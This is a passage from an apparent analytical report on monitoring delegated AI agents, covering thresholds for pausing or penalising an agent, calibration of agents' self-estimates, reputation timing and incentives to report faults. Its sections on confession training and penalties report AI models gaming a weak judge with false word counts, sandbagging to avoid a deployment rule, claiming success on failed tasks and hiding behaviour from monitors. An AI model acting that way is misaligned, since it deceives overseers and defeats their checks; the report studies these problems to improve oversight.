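
B knows data w such that hash(w) = h and P(w) is true

A receives the hash *h* and the proof, but not *w*. The mathematics makes it practically impossible for B to produce a valid proof of a false statement. Tomašev and colleagues also mention computing on encrypted data, where B would run an agreed check on files that stay encrypted throughout, and only A could decrypt the result.

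Trusted hardware proves which program ran. The processor runs the program in a sealed area that the computer's owner should not be able to read or change, and signs a hash of the program. A compares this hash with that of the version it approved, and sends the data only if they match. A still has to trust the processor's maker. An approved program can also fail. For example, a language model can put prices in the wrong unit while running exactly the code A expected.

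A proof covers only the property the parties wrote into it. If *P* requires every price to have the same digits in both databases, B can prove it met the requirement even though the $20 shirt will go on sale for 20 cents. Adding the unit of currency to *P* would fix this, but someone has to think of it before the job starts.

The proof also applies only to the data whose hash is *h*. For the product records, A can calculate *h* from its own snapshot of the source. A has no copy of the files that C creates, so it has to get *h* from B or C, and either could supply the hash of different files.

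## Why different uses need different thresholds and timing

Even good evidence often leaves A unsure. Suppose the database log shows B deleting 200 rows from the source product table at minute 12. B may have started deleting the catalogue early, which would breach its terms, or it may be removing temporary rows it created. A's monitor estimates a 10% chance that B is deleting the catalogue early. A could pause B, refuse to pay the $200 or put a mark on B's public record. For each step, A has to decide how likely the breach must be to justify it.

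Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *C* the cost of acting when nothing is wrong, and *L* the cost of doing nothing when the fault is real. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is cheaper when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + L).

This is a case of a general rule for classifiers. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends estimating the probability first, then choosing the option with the lowest expected cost.

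To apply it to B, suppose a needless pause costs $50 and a real deletion that nobody stops costs $10,000. Wrongly refusing to pay would lead to a $500 dispute, while paying for a breach would waste $200. A false public mark would cost B's owner $2,000 in lost work, and a missing one would cost the next shop $500.

| Response | C | L | Act when p is above | Expected cost of acting at p = 10% | Expected cost of doing nothing at p = 10% |
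|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause B | $50 | $10,000 | 0.5% | $45 | $1,000 |
| Refuse to pay | $500 | $200 | 71% | $450 | $20 |
| Mark B's public record | $2,000 | $500 | 80% | $1,800 | $50 |

Because the costs differ so much, no single alarm level is best for every response. At 10%, A should pause B but leave the payment and the public record alone for now, for a total expected cost of $45 + $20 + $50 = $115. If a single alarm triggered all three responses at 10%, the total would be $2,295. If A set the alarm at 80% to protect B's reputation, nothing would happen at 10% and the total would be $1,070, nearly all of it from the unprotected catalogue.

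The thresholds depend on the costs. If a pause would save only half of the catalogue, *L* falls to $5,000 and the threshold rises to about 1%. Other people bear both costs of the public mark, so A has little reason of its own to wait for 80%, and a marketplace should probably set that threshold.

Performance data needs no threshold. If each of 100 jobs has a 10% chance of having failed, about ten of them failed. Counting only jobs with more than a 50% chance as failures would record none, while counting every job above 0.5% would record 100.

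Many monitors give a flag instead of a probability, but the same rule applies to the chance that a flag is right. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single faults in 300 runs of a simulated support desk and mixed in 100 clean runs. A language model told to check each step flagged 86% of the faults and none of the clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of jobs had faults, every flag would be right at a false-alarm rate of zero, but only 55% would be right at 3.6%.

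With B's costs, 55% is high enough to justify a pause but too low to justify refusing payment or making a public mark. A would need about 200 clean test runs without a false alarm to be confident enough to refuse payment on a flag alone, and about 325 to make a public mark.

### Sending a probability instead of an alarm

A monitor could send everyone the same 10% estimate and let each user apply their own threshold, rather than setting the alarm level itself. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) argues for this separation because a single predictor can then serve people with different stakes and remain useful when those stakes change.

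*Omnipredictors* (2021) proved that a suitably trained predictor can serve many different users even if its designer doesn't know their costs in advance. Each user adjusts the prediction to their own losses and does nearly as well as they would with the best rule from a chosen class. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, showed that this takes less data than some earlier methods required. A good enough probability can therefore remove the conflict over thresholds.

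The main requirement is calibration. A forecast is calibrated if, among all the events to which it gives a 10% chance, 10% turn out to be real:

P(fault is real | forecast = q) = q

If this holds, each user can put *q* directly into the threshold rule. If events rated 10% are actually real 90% of the time, A would still pause B, but it would pay for a breach and leave it off the public record.

AI agents are often badly calibrated about their own work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs, then asked each model to review the finished repairs and estimate their chance of success. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but its actual success rate was 35%. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have replaced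 all three, so the exact gaps may be out of date.

Estimates made during the work, which A would need to decide whether to pause it, were not much better. In 97% of runs, Claude became less confident as the work went on, but its confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Three quarters of the way through, its average estimate of its chance of success was only 17%, which was too pessimistic.

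A statistical correction can remove this kind of bias. For GPT, it cut the average gap between forecast and reality from 0.42 to 0.01. But the original estimates had only a 58% chance of ranking a successful repair above a failed one, compared with 50% for guessing, and shifting every estimate down doesn't improve the ranking. According to *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025), adjusting a poor forecast to suit one user's losses also may not work for a user with different losses.

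A calibrated forecast can be useless. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a constant forecast. If 5% of B's jobs fail, a monitor that gives every job a 5% chance of failure is perfectly calibrated, but with the costs above, A would pause every job and never refuse payment. A needs forecasts that also differ between good jobs and bad ones.

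### Training for calibrated forecasts

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to state better probabilities while it worked on simulated household tasks. At each step the agent stated a confidence *c* that it would eventually succeed. Once the run ended, with *Y* equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, part of its reward was

1 − (c − Y)²

This reward favors honest estimates. If the real chance of success is 70%, an agent that states 70% receives an average reward of 0.79, while one that states 100% receives 0.70. Training cut the average calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the agent's success rate.

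Most of the improvement came from recognising which tasks the agent would fail, which was possible from the first step. Telling a failing attempt from a successful attempt at the same task was harder. Recognising tasks that B would fail would help A decide whether to hire B, but a pause at minute 12 depends on telling whether B's current attempt is failing.

An average error of 0.12 is also far too large to use with a threshold of 0.5%. Suppose a monitor puts the chance of a real fault at 0.4% for events where the true rate is 2%. The gap is only 1.6 percentage points, but A would let B continue at an expected cost of $200 when a pause would cost $49. To show that the true rate for such events was below 0.5%, A would need to see about 600 of them without a real fault, by the same calculation as for B's clean jobs.

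Calibration at each step doesn't guarantee calibration for the whole job either, because errors at different steps can be related. Suppose B moves the catalogue in ten batches, each with a 1% chance of failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6%. If a single mistake about the price format would spoil all ten batches together, the chance is 1%. A monitor's 1% estimate for each batch would be correct in both cases, so A couldn't tell from it which figure to use for the job.

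Lin and colleagues also tested agents built on four models in runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averages over all stages hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. Late overconfidence would be a problem in the database job, because B is supposed to delete the source at the end.

A separate program can instead estimate the probability from the pattern of an agent's whole run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that this approach was better calibrated than competing methods across eight benchmarks. An estimate that needs the complete run comes too late to pause B, but it could still inform the payment or B's performance record.

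### A probability of what?

Different decisions depend on different facts, so even a perfect probability for one fact can be the wrong one to use for another decision. A should pause B if the source is losing records it can't recover. A should refuse payment if B broke the deletion term. A public mark against B is useful to other shops if B is likely to do the same to them.

Suppose A is 90% sure from the log that product records are disappearing. The retailer's own clean-up program could be responsible, so the chance that B broke its terms is only 50%. If B did, it may have followed a faulty instruction that its owner has since corrected, which leaves a 20% chance that B would repeat the mistake elsewhere. With the thresholds above, A should pause B and do nothing else. If the monitor sent only the 90% figure, A might also refuse payment and mark B's record.

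The theory of predictors that serve many users doesn't solve this problem, because it covers users who weigh errors differently when predicting the same outcome. Here there are three outcomes, and estimating each one takes different evidence.

In Mohammadi's experiment, a second judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, such as issuing a correct refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. No later correction could make those flags useful evidence about eligibility checks, because the judge never saw whether the agent had made them.

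A monitor that serves several users therefore has to keep the underlying observations, such as the delete command, the login that issued it and the rows it affected. Each user can then estimate the probability they need.

### When each user needs the news

The uses also differ in how long they can wait. A has to hear about a possible deletion in time to stop it, but the verdict on a complete transfer normally waits until minute 60. Performance data can wait even longer, and may have to if a pricing fault is discovered only when the shop opens.

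It can be worth delaying a public mark even after the probability of fault passes the mark's threshold. Suppose there is an 85% chance that B is at fault. Marking B's record now has an expected cost of 15% × $2,000 = $300. A could pay $50 for an investigation that settles the matter by tomorrow. If there is a 20% chance that another shop hires B in the meantime, the delay has an expected cost of 85% × 20% × $500 = $85. Waiting has a total expected cost of $135, so the marketplace should wait. The pause should not be delayed in this way, because the catalogue would be gone by tomorrow.

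### How grouped ratings can improve conduct

Delaying public ratings can also give people a stronger incentive to behave well. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) studies partners who work together repeatedly but see only imperfect signs of each other's conduct. If the partners could observe each other perfectly, faster reporting would help them cooperate, just as a lower interest rate would. When the signs are imperfect, faster reporting can make cooperation harder.

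A simplified version with B shows why. Suppose B's owner saves $30 on a job by skipping checks. Clients give a bad rating to 10% of careful jobs and 40% of careless ones. If the marketplace publishes every rating immediately, a bad one must cost B's owner at least

$30 ÷ (0.40 − 0.10) = $100

in future business, or skipping the checks will pay. But a careful B also gets a bad rating on one job in ten, so it loses an average of $10 per job through no fault of its own.

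Now suppose the marketplace publishes a report after every two jobs, and lowers B's standing only if both ratings are bad. If B is careful on both jobs, the chance of this is 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If it is careless on one, the chance is 4% (0.4 × 0.1). To deter carelessness, the loss of standing has to cost B $30 ÷ 0.03 = $1,000. A careful B loses standing once in a hundred pairs of jobs, so its average loss is $10 per pair, or $5 per job.

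| Jobs in each report | When B loses standing | Loss of future business needed | Average loss per job for a careful B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rating is bad | $100 | $10.00 |
| 2 | Both ratings are bad | $1,000 | $5.00 |
| 3 | All three ratings are bad | $10,000 | $3.33 |

One threat of punishment now deters carelessness in several jobs, and careful agents are punished less often. This matters because unfair ratings keep even the best-designed reputation system below full efficiency, according to *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*.

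*How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile?* (Dellarocas, 2006) applies the idea to markets such as eBay. It proposes updating a seller's profile every *k* sales with a summary of the last *k* ratings. This can produce more cooperation than publishing each rating immediately, and Dellarocas derives the best value of *k*.

The result requires noisy ratings, because with perfectly accurate ones a careful seller would never be punished unfairly and grouping would save nothing. It also requires sellers to have enough future profit at stake. In the example, B's owner can't lose $1,000 in future business if it expects only $300.

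Dellarocas also assumes pure moral hazard, meaning that every seller can do good work if they choose to. This assumption fits AI agents less well, because the threat of a bad report does little to prevent honest mistakes.

*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) shows that patient players can sustain cooperation even when information arrives after random delays, by waiting before they respond so that late signals have time to arrive. This is reassuring for a marketplace whose faults take weeks to surface, but it doesn't justify adding a delay where none exists.

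### What delay costs new customers

While ratings are withheld, other shops may hire an agent already known to be failing. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Research by Chrysanthos Dellarocas* describes this risk as part of the central trade-off. Frequent updates can penalize honest sellers because of noise, while infrequent updates give a fraudulent seller time to deceive more buyers.

Suppose B's owner switches to a cheaper model just after the marketplace updates B's profile, and B's failure rate rises from 5% to 40%. If the marketplace updates the profile every ten jobs, the switch causes three or four extra failures before the next update. If it updates the profile every 100 jobs, the switch causes 35. At $500 per failure, the extra failures cost B's customers about $1,750 with the shorter interval and $17,500 with the longer one.

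Buyers can also learn a lot from fairly few ratings. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) combined eBay data with a survey and a model of how buyers interpret reviews, and estimated that after 25 transactions buyers could correctly identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time, despite biased ratings. With an interval of 25 jobs, a new customer could therefore miss most of what they need to know. If a similar figure held for AI agents, that would be a reason to use much shorter intervals.

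Evidence from eBay also suggests that more informative ratings improve conduct. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that market outcomes improved after buyers' reports became more accurate, mainly because moral hazard fell. They did not find the higher rate of exit they would have expected if bad sellers had simply left. This result is evidence against hiding what buyers know, but it doesn't show whether a short delay does harm, because they studied a change in the accuracy of reports, not their speed.

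Theory gives only limited support to withholding information permanently. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) finds that full disclosure is best in a standard case where the seller chooses a single kind of effort and better results are stronger evidence of more effort. Partial disclosure can be better when effort mainly changes the risk of extreme results.

### Private alerts with delayed public scores

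A marketplace could send alerts to A immediately and update B's public score every ten jobs. A would learn about the deletion at minute 12 and could pause B, while the marketplace collected enough evidence for a fair score. This would largely resolve the conflict over timing for minor faults with noisy evidence, such as a few late batches.

But the two parts can interfere with each other. Grouped ratings deter carelessness only while B's owner doesn't know how the earlier jobs went. In the example with two jobs per report, B has to think there is a 10% chance that the first rating was bad. Being careless on the second job then adds 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.1) × $1,000 = $30 to its expected losses, which is exactly what it would save.

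A private alert may give B that information, because B will notice if A pauses the job. B can also learn from the absence of a pause. If an uninterrupted first job lowers the chance of a bad rating from 10% to 2%, carelessness on the second job adds only $6 to B's expected losses, which is less than B saves by skipping the checks. The marketplace could restore B's incentive to do the checks by making the loss of standing cost $5,000, if B has that much future business to lose.

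The other weakness is that A's alert protects only A. If a pharmacy hires B at minute 30, while A is still investigating the deletion, a delayed score would leave the pharmacy to discover on its own any problem with B. Established delegators with their own monitors would also have better information than first-time customers, who rely most on the public score.

The threshold rule supports an exception for severe faults. If an unwarned customer could lose a catalogue worth $10,000 instead of $500, the threshold for a public mark falls from 80% to $2,000 ÷ $12,000, or about 17%. A temporary notice that an incident is under investigation might cost an innocent B only $500, which would lower the threshold to about 5%. The 10% suspicion at minute 12 would then justify a notice to the pharmacy, but not a lasting mark on B's record.

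## What happens to reporting when findings lead to penalties

Waiting for better evidence before marking B's record makes unfair marks less likely, but some of that evidence has to come from B. At minute 20, B notices that C has been using an old product list, so 300 pictures may belong to the wrong products. If B tells A now, C can redo them for $30. If nobody finds out until the shop opens, the mistake will cost the retailer $2,000. But B's owner could lose its $200 if B reports the problem.

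This is an example of a more general argument:

1. The delegatee learns of some failures before the delegator does, and of others that the delegator would never find.
2. Whether it reports them depends on what happens to it, or to its owner, afterwards.
3. Penalties for admitted failures therefore reduce admissions.
4. So enforcement and reputation can make failures harder to detect.

Tomašev and colleagues expect reputation to have the opposite effect. They think it gives agents a strong incentive to act reliably and truthfully, because a damaged reputation would reduce their future earnings. That holds if an agent can expect to lose more by hiding a failure than by admitting it, given the chance that it is never caught.

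### The price of an admission

Let *d* be the chance that A finds a fault without B's help. B's owner loses *P*ₐ if B admits the fault, and *P*ₕ if B hides it and A finds it. Admitting it is cheaper when

Pₐ < d × Pₕ

Suppose B's owner loses the $200 fee whether B admits a fault or A finds it, and A would find 30% of the faults B hides. Admitting a fault then costs the owner $200, while hiding it costs $60 on average, so the owner does better if B hides it.

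A can rely less on B's reports by finding more faults itself. If A compares every picture's file name with its own product list, it doesn't need B to report the mix-up, so penalties can't keep A from learning about it. The same is true of faults A can find by checking row counts and database logs. Penalties can still reduce what A learns, mainly about facts that leave no trace where A can look, such as B's guess about an unclear price field or a warning in C's messages. They can also cause A to learn of a fault too late, for example at minute 60 when B knew at minute 20.

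Lowering the penalty for admissions would also help, but it can make B's owner less careful. Suppose careful work costs the owner $10 a job and cuts the chance of a fault from 25% to 5%. Care pays only if a fault costs the owner more than $10 ÷ 0.20 = $50. The penalty for an admitted fault therefore has to be high enough to encourage care and low enough to encourage honesty:

| Chance that A finds a hidden fault | Penalty for a hidden fault | Penalties for an admitted fault that achieve both |
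|---|---|---|
| 20% | $200 | None: it would have to be above $50 and below $40 |
| 30% | $200 | $50 to $60 |
| 30% | $600 | $50 to $180 |

Penalising concealment more heavily, as in the last row, lets A set a much larger penalty for reported faults before B gains by hiding them. But it is hard to prove that B knew about a fault. If the $600 penalty applies only to faults that B knew about, B's owner can avoid it by having B check nothing. If it applies to every unreported fault, B has a reason to look for faults, but its owner also pays for those that B honestly missed. For a careful B that overlooks half of its faults, this would cost the owner 2.5% × 30% × $600 = $4.50 per job.

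### Agents that have no interest in the fee

Whether its owner receives $200 may not affect what an AI agent reports. In Advani's recordings, agents claimed success on tasks they had failed even when no fee was at stake, so removing penalties would not make every report accurate.

The owner does care about the fee, though, and the owner decides which version of B to run. Suppose two versions each fail in ten jobs out of 100, and A finds 30% of the failures they don't admit. One version admits six of its failures and loses the fee for 7.2 jobs on average, or $1,440. The other admits two and loses the fee for 4.4 jobs, or $880. An owner that keeps the more profitable version will choose the less honest one, perhaps without knowing why it earns more. Training can have a similar effect, because a model trained to satisfy its monitor may learn to hide a behaviour instead of giving it up.

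This is a prediction from incentives, not an observation of a real market for agents. The evidence that penalties reduce reporting comes from people.

### Immunity for pilots who report mistakes

In April 1975, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary programme for reporting safety problems. By August it had arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that reporters would be more forthcoming if a third party protected their anonymity.

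Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report safety problems to NASA. NASA removes the names from the reports. It stamps the date on the part of the form that identifies the reporter and sends that part back without keeping a copy. The FAA doesn't ask for the names and can't use the reports to punish anyone. Reports of crimes and accidents are exceptions, and NASA passes them on with the names included.

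The FAA may still learn of a violation in another way. It can then make a formal finding against the person, but it imposes no fine and suspends no licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years.
- The person reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

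The words "should have known" stop people from gaining an advantage by not looking. The FAA also keeps the finding and removes only the penalty, much as A could leave a verdict of Violated in place and reduce the payment. Deliberate violations get no protection, so a similar rule for agents would not excuse B for looking up supplier names in a customer table.

These rules don't show how much immunity increases reporting, but Denmark offers more direct evidence. In 1997, a freedom of information law forced its aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. The Danish Civil Aviation Administration (2007) says there were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. In 2001, a new law made reporting mandatory but confidential and free from punishment. A paper published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describes a clear improvement in reporting over the next two years.

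In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers after a Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its take-off in 1998 because another aircraft was crossing the runway. The court found them partly to blame but didn't punish them. Even so, incident reports from controllers fell by 50%, according to an article by Julian Moxon. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, blamed poor reporting in most European states on a lack of legal protection, according to FlightGlobal.

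The Danish case resembles the use of monitoring for reputation, because publicity discouraged reports, while the Dutch case is closer to enforcement. Neither had a comparison group, and the figures come from organisations that wanted more protection for reporters. Fewer incidents are unlikely to explain the whole drop in reports, since each country would have had to suddenly become twice as safe.

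A marketplace for agents could copy parts of the American system. An independent body could collect reports of faults, remove the names and warn other shops about problems such as a confusing price field. But anonymity would not protect B from a penalty by A, because A knows that B moved its catalogue. A ten-day reporting deadline is also too long for a retailer that needs C to redo the pictures before minute 60. A could instead offer to waive most of the penalty for an inadvertent fault if B reports it within two minutes of when B noticed it or should have noticed it.

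### Separating coaching from pay

Managers face a similar problem when the same conversation is meant to both improve an employee's work and settle their pay. Meyer, Kay and French studied this at General Electric in "Split Roles in Performance Appraisal", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1965. They recommended separate conversations for the two purposes. According to a summary by SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, the study found that criticism made employees less likely to achieve their goals and that praise had little effect.

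A Gallup article describes research in which criticism made employees defensive, and those who heard more of it performed worse afterwards. According to the article, annual reviews often take place around the time of salary adjustments.

These findings support separating feedback from pay, but they are only indirect support for the argument about reporting, because they concern how well people worked after criticism, not whether they admitted mistakes. There is also no reason to assume a language model reacts to criticism as an employee does. If separation helps with AI agents, it probably does so by changing what their developers reward.

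### Training a model to confess

Developers often train a model with a single reward that combines correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. A model that takes a shortcut may then get a higher reward by hiding it than by mentioning it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove this incentive.

After the model gives its main answer, a system message prompts it to produce a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implied instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. So a model that cheats on a test and admits it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission.

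OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged across the tests, the chance that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all runs, not just those in which the model misbehaved. The share of misbehaviour it hid would then be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of the runs, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

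Most of the missed cases came from confusion, such as when the instructions were unclear or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions worked even when the model gave its main answer without written reasoning.

Why wouldn't the model learn to deceive the judge of its confessions too? Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that the truth is usually easier to support. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. It will earn more by cheating. But if it can then show the judge exactly how it cheated, an honest confession may succeed more than 50% of the time, while a denial would still fool the judge only half the time. In general, confessing pays when

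P(judge accepts an honest confession) > P(judge accepts a false denial)

One of OpenAI's experiments tested this with a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became less accurate at spotting failures. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the model confessed more often as training went on, eventually in nearly 100% of the cases where it had failed.

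The result is encouraging, but a false word count is easy to check once someone points it out. If a judge can't inspect B's work on the catalogue, it might accept "nothing went wrong" 90% of the time, and an honest confession would then have to succeed even more often. A model could also admit a trivial fault and leave out a serious one, which the judge would notice only by checking the whole job.

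Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the instruction it had broken and less likely to say it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. The model often admitted giving wrong answers, but not that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored above 50%.

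The researchers also gave monitors the confessions, the model's written reasoning, or both. Confessions improved detection on some tests, but on many they were less useful than the reasoning. The tests mostly looked for outside influences, such as a hint, rather than for wrongdoing, so they were not ideal for evaluating confessions. Barak and colleagues also point out a more basic limitation, which is that a model may answer honestly about what a confession covers without revealing a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

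*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates honesty from the main task in another way, by putting the honest reporter in a small set of additional weights that stays switched off while the main model works. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the model does the task, whereas confession training changes the weights that the model uses for both the task and the confession. The paper also describes work by Li and colleagues, who trained models to admit simple factual mistakes and found that the models then also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests.

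OpenAI calls its method a proof of concept because the training was on a small scale. The results show that a developer can make confessions more likely by rewarding them separately, but not that the confessions would continue in a market where the developer loses money for each one. If A withholds $200 whenever B confesses, B's owner has a reason to stop asking for confessions, hide them from A or train B not to confess. Confessions also couldn't have revealed the prices in cents, because B hadn't detected them.

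### Paying for speed and record counts

Penalties and bonuses also affect how much effort B puts into looking for faults. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which the employer can measure only part of the work. In one of its examples, teachers paid according to test scores may spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity or creative thinking. Likewise, a factory that pays for each finished item may get more items but of lower quality.

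Their model of a building contractor shows how strong this effect can be. The contractor spends effort *t*₁ on qualities that the customer can't measure, such as attention to detail, and *t*₂ on something measurable, such as finishing on time. The job's value is V(t₁, t₂), and a job with no attention to detail is worthless, so V(0, t₂) = 0. The customer pays

a × measured performance + b

where *b* is a fixed fee and *a* is the size of the bonus. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for the fixed fee alone and doesn't mind how to divide it between the two activities. If *a* is zero, the customer can ask for a sensible mix and get it. With any bonus above zero, an hour of *t*₂ earns more than an hour of *t*₁, so the contractor moves all its effort to *t*₂ and the job becomes worthless. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

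Suppose A pays B a bonus of $5 for each minute B finishes early, as long as the record count is right. A ten-minute trial purchase would cost B's owner $50 and could only reveal a problem that A doesn't pay B to find. If the owner also loses its fee when B admits a fault, B has even less reason to look for one. B would skip the trial purchase and deliver the records sooner, but the $20 shirt would go on sale for 20 cents.

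A flat fee would remove the reason to rush, but it might not be enough to get the trial purchase done. The contractor in the model will do some work without a bonus, but B's owner pays for computing time and may save money by having B do less of both the transfer and the checking. The result also depends on the two activities competing for effort. If comparing records carefully also helped B move them faster, a speed bonus would do less harm and could even encourage the comparison.

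Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A could pay B for speed and give a different agent a fixed fee to test the shop. B would then have no checks to skip, though A would have to leave enough time for testing after B finished.

### When B knows that A is watching

If paying for results makes B neglect what A can't measure, A could also watch B's actions. The informativeness principle supports this, because in Holmström's model extra information about an agent's conduct never hurts the employer. Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2004) shows that such information can hurt the employer when the agent is motivated by its reputation instead of by payments tied to the result.

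In a version of Prat's example about catalogues, half the catalogues need their prices converted and the other half need a plain copy. Half the agents are skilled. A skilled agent always recognises a catalogue that needs conversion, but does no better than chance on the others. An unskilled agent does no better than chance on any catalogue. Neither A nor the agent knows whether the agent is skilled.

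If B follows its own judgement, it makes the right choice in five jobs out of eight on average. When A sees only the results, it puts the chance that B is skilled at 60% after a success and 33% after a failure. B looks more skilled when it succeeds, so it follows its judgement.

Now suppose A also sees what B did. If A expects B to follow its judgement, its estimates of the chance that B is skilled are:

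| B's choice | The prices needed conversion | A plain copy was right |
|---|---|---|
| Convert | 67% | 50% |
| Copy | 0% | 50% |

Converting sometimes makes B look better than copying and never makes it look worse, so B will convert every catalogue, even when it thinks a plain copy would be right. B succeeds in only half of its jobs, and A learns nothing about B's skill because every agent does the same.

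This happens only when one choice is a much stronger sign of skill than the other. If skilled agents also recognised at least 75% of the catalogues that needed a plain copy, B could follow its judgement while A watched, and A would benefit from watching because it would learn more about B's skill. The problem also doesn't arise with a simple prohibition, because A wants B to stay out of the customer tables, even if B does so because A is watching.

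Some suggestive evidence comes from investment funds. Prat cites a study by Lakonishok and colleagues in which US pension funds earned lower returns than mutual funds. Pension fund clients discuss the investment strategy with their managers, while mutual fund investors mostly see the returns. Pension fund managers may therefore choose investments that make them look competent, though the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

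Prat also finds that observing an agent's actions is safer when the employer is more likely to see the results, because an agent that chooses what looks right risks being exposed by a bad outcome. Prat therefore advises against revealing an action before its consequences are known. A marketplace could follow this advice by publishing B's conversion choices only after the shop has opened, but A can't wait that long to check for an early deletion.

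Fox and Van Weelden point out in *Costly transparency* that seeing the results of an expert's decisions can also make those decisions worse when one kind of mistake costs much more than the other. An expert who wants to look competent may choose whatever is most likely to be right. Suppose B is 90% sure that it can safely delete the source. The 10% chance of losing a $10,000 catalogue costs the retailer $1,000 on average, while waiting for another check costs at most $50. If A rates B by how often its decisions turn out well, B has a reason to delete anyway. A could weight each mistake by its cost, but B will still have a reason to delete if other shops look only at its success rate.

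## Serving several purposes with one monitoring system

Some of these problems arise only when a particular reader sees a record too early or too much of it. For example, A needs to know about an early deletion at once, but publishing B's conversion choices before the shop opens would encourage B to choose whatever looks skilled. The retailer could run a separate monitoring system for each of the five uses, or run one system and control who reads what.

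### One system or five

The first argument for sharing one monitoring system is that it saves money, because the five uses need much of the same evidence. In the storage experiment, holding back an agent's report until a check had passed added 5% to 17% to spending on two models. As a rough estimate, if each of the five uses collected its own evidence at a similar cost, monitoring would add 25% to 85%, or $50 to $170 on a $200 job.

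Separate monitoring systems can also produce conflicting records. Suppose the program that can pause B records a stall at minute 25, while the program that decides on payment uses another log and records the same stall at minute 23. B's owner will then cite whichever time favors it. Databases of AI incidents have a similar problem. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that each database uses its own criteria, so the counts may not be comparable.

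A shared record also makes errors easier to correct. If an entry turns out to be wrong, A can fix it once and find every decision that relied on it. With five separate systems, somebody has to find and fix the error in each one.

The first reason to use separate systems is to encourage candour. A shared system could send B's admission at minute 20 straight into the record that determines its fee and public score, without the protection that NASA gives pilots.

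Separate systems also expose less private data. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a firm can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Removing names may not be enough, because timestamps and details of an agent's activity can still identify its user. For example, a log showing that an agent moved 10,000 shoe records on the night a well-known shoe shop closed for maintenance would identify the shop.

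Finally, a shared system can fail for every purpose at once. If two independent systems are each down 1% of the time, both are down at the same time only 0.01% of the time. If A has one log and it goes down at minute 25, A may be unable to pause B or to prove later what B did. A single wrong entry can do similar damage. If the database attributes somebody else's query to B, A may pause B, refuse to pay it and report it to other shops.

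These reasons justify separating some parts of the monitoring, but not collecting everything five times. Five systems that all read B's own log would still miss whatever the log omits. Candour requires a protected route for admissions, and protection against an outage requires one alarm that works without the shared log.

### One event record with separate readers

A middle course is for the database, A, B and C all to add signed entries to one event record, which nobody can edit afterwards. Each entry gives the time, the login, the command and the number of rows affected, but not the contents of the rows or any judgement about whether anyone did anything wrong. Each use of the record has its own program, which reads only the entries it needs and stores its decision separately, with a reference to those entries.

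For sensitive work, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a trusted service that supplies anonymised or pseudonymised statements of progress instead of raw logs. The same service could keep the monitoring record and enforce the rules for reading it.

Whether anyone can require such a record depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation governs, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A, B and C belong to different companies, so their marketplace would have to make the record a condition of joining. On the open internet nobody could impose that condition, and A might have only its own logs.

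For the database job, the rules could look like this. The percentages for acting come from the costs assumed earlier, and the other figures are illustrations:

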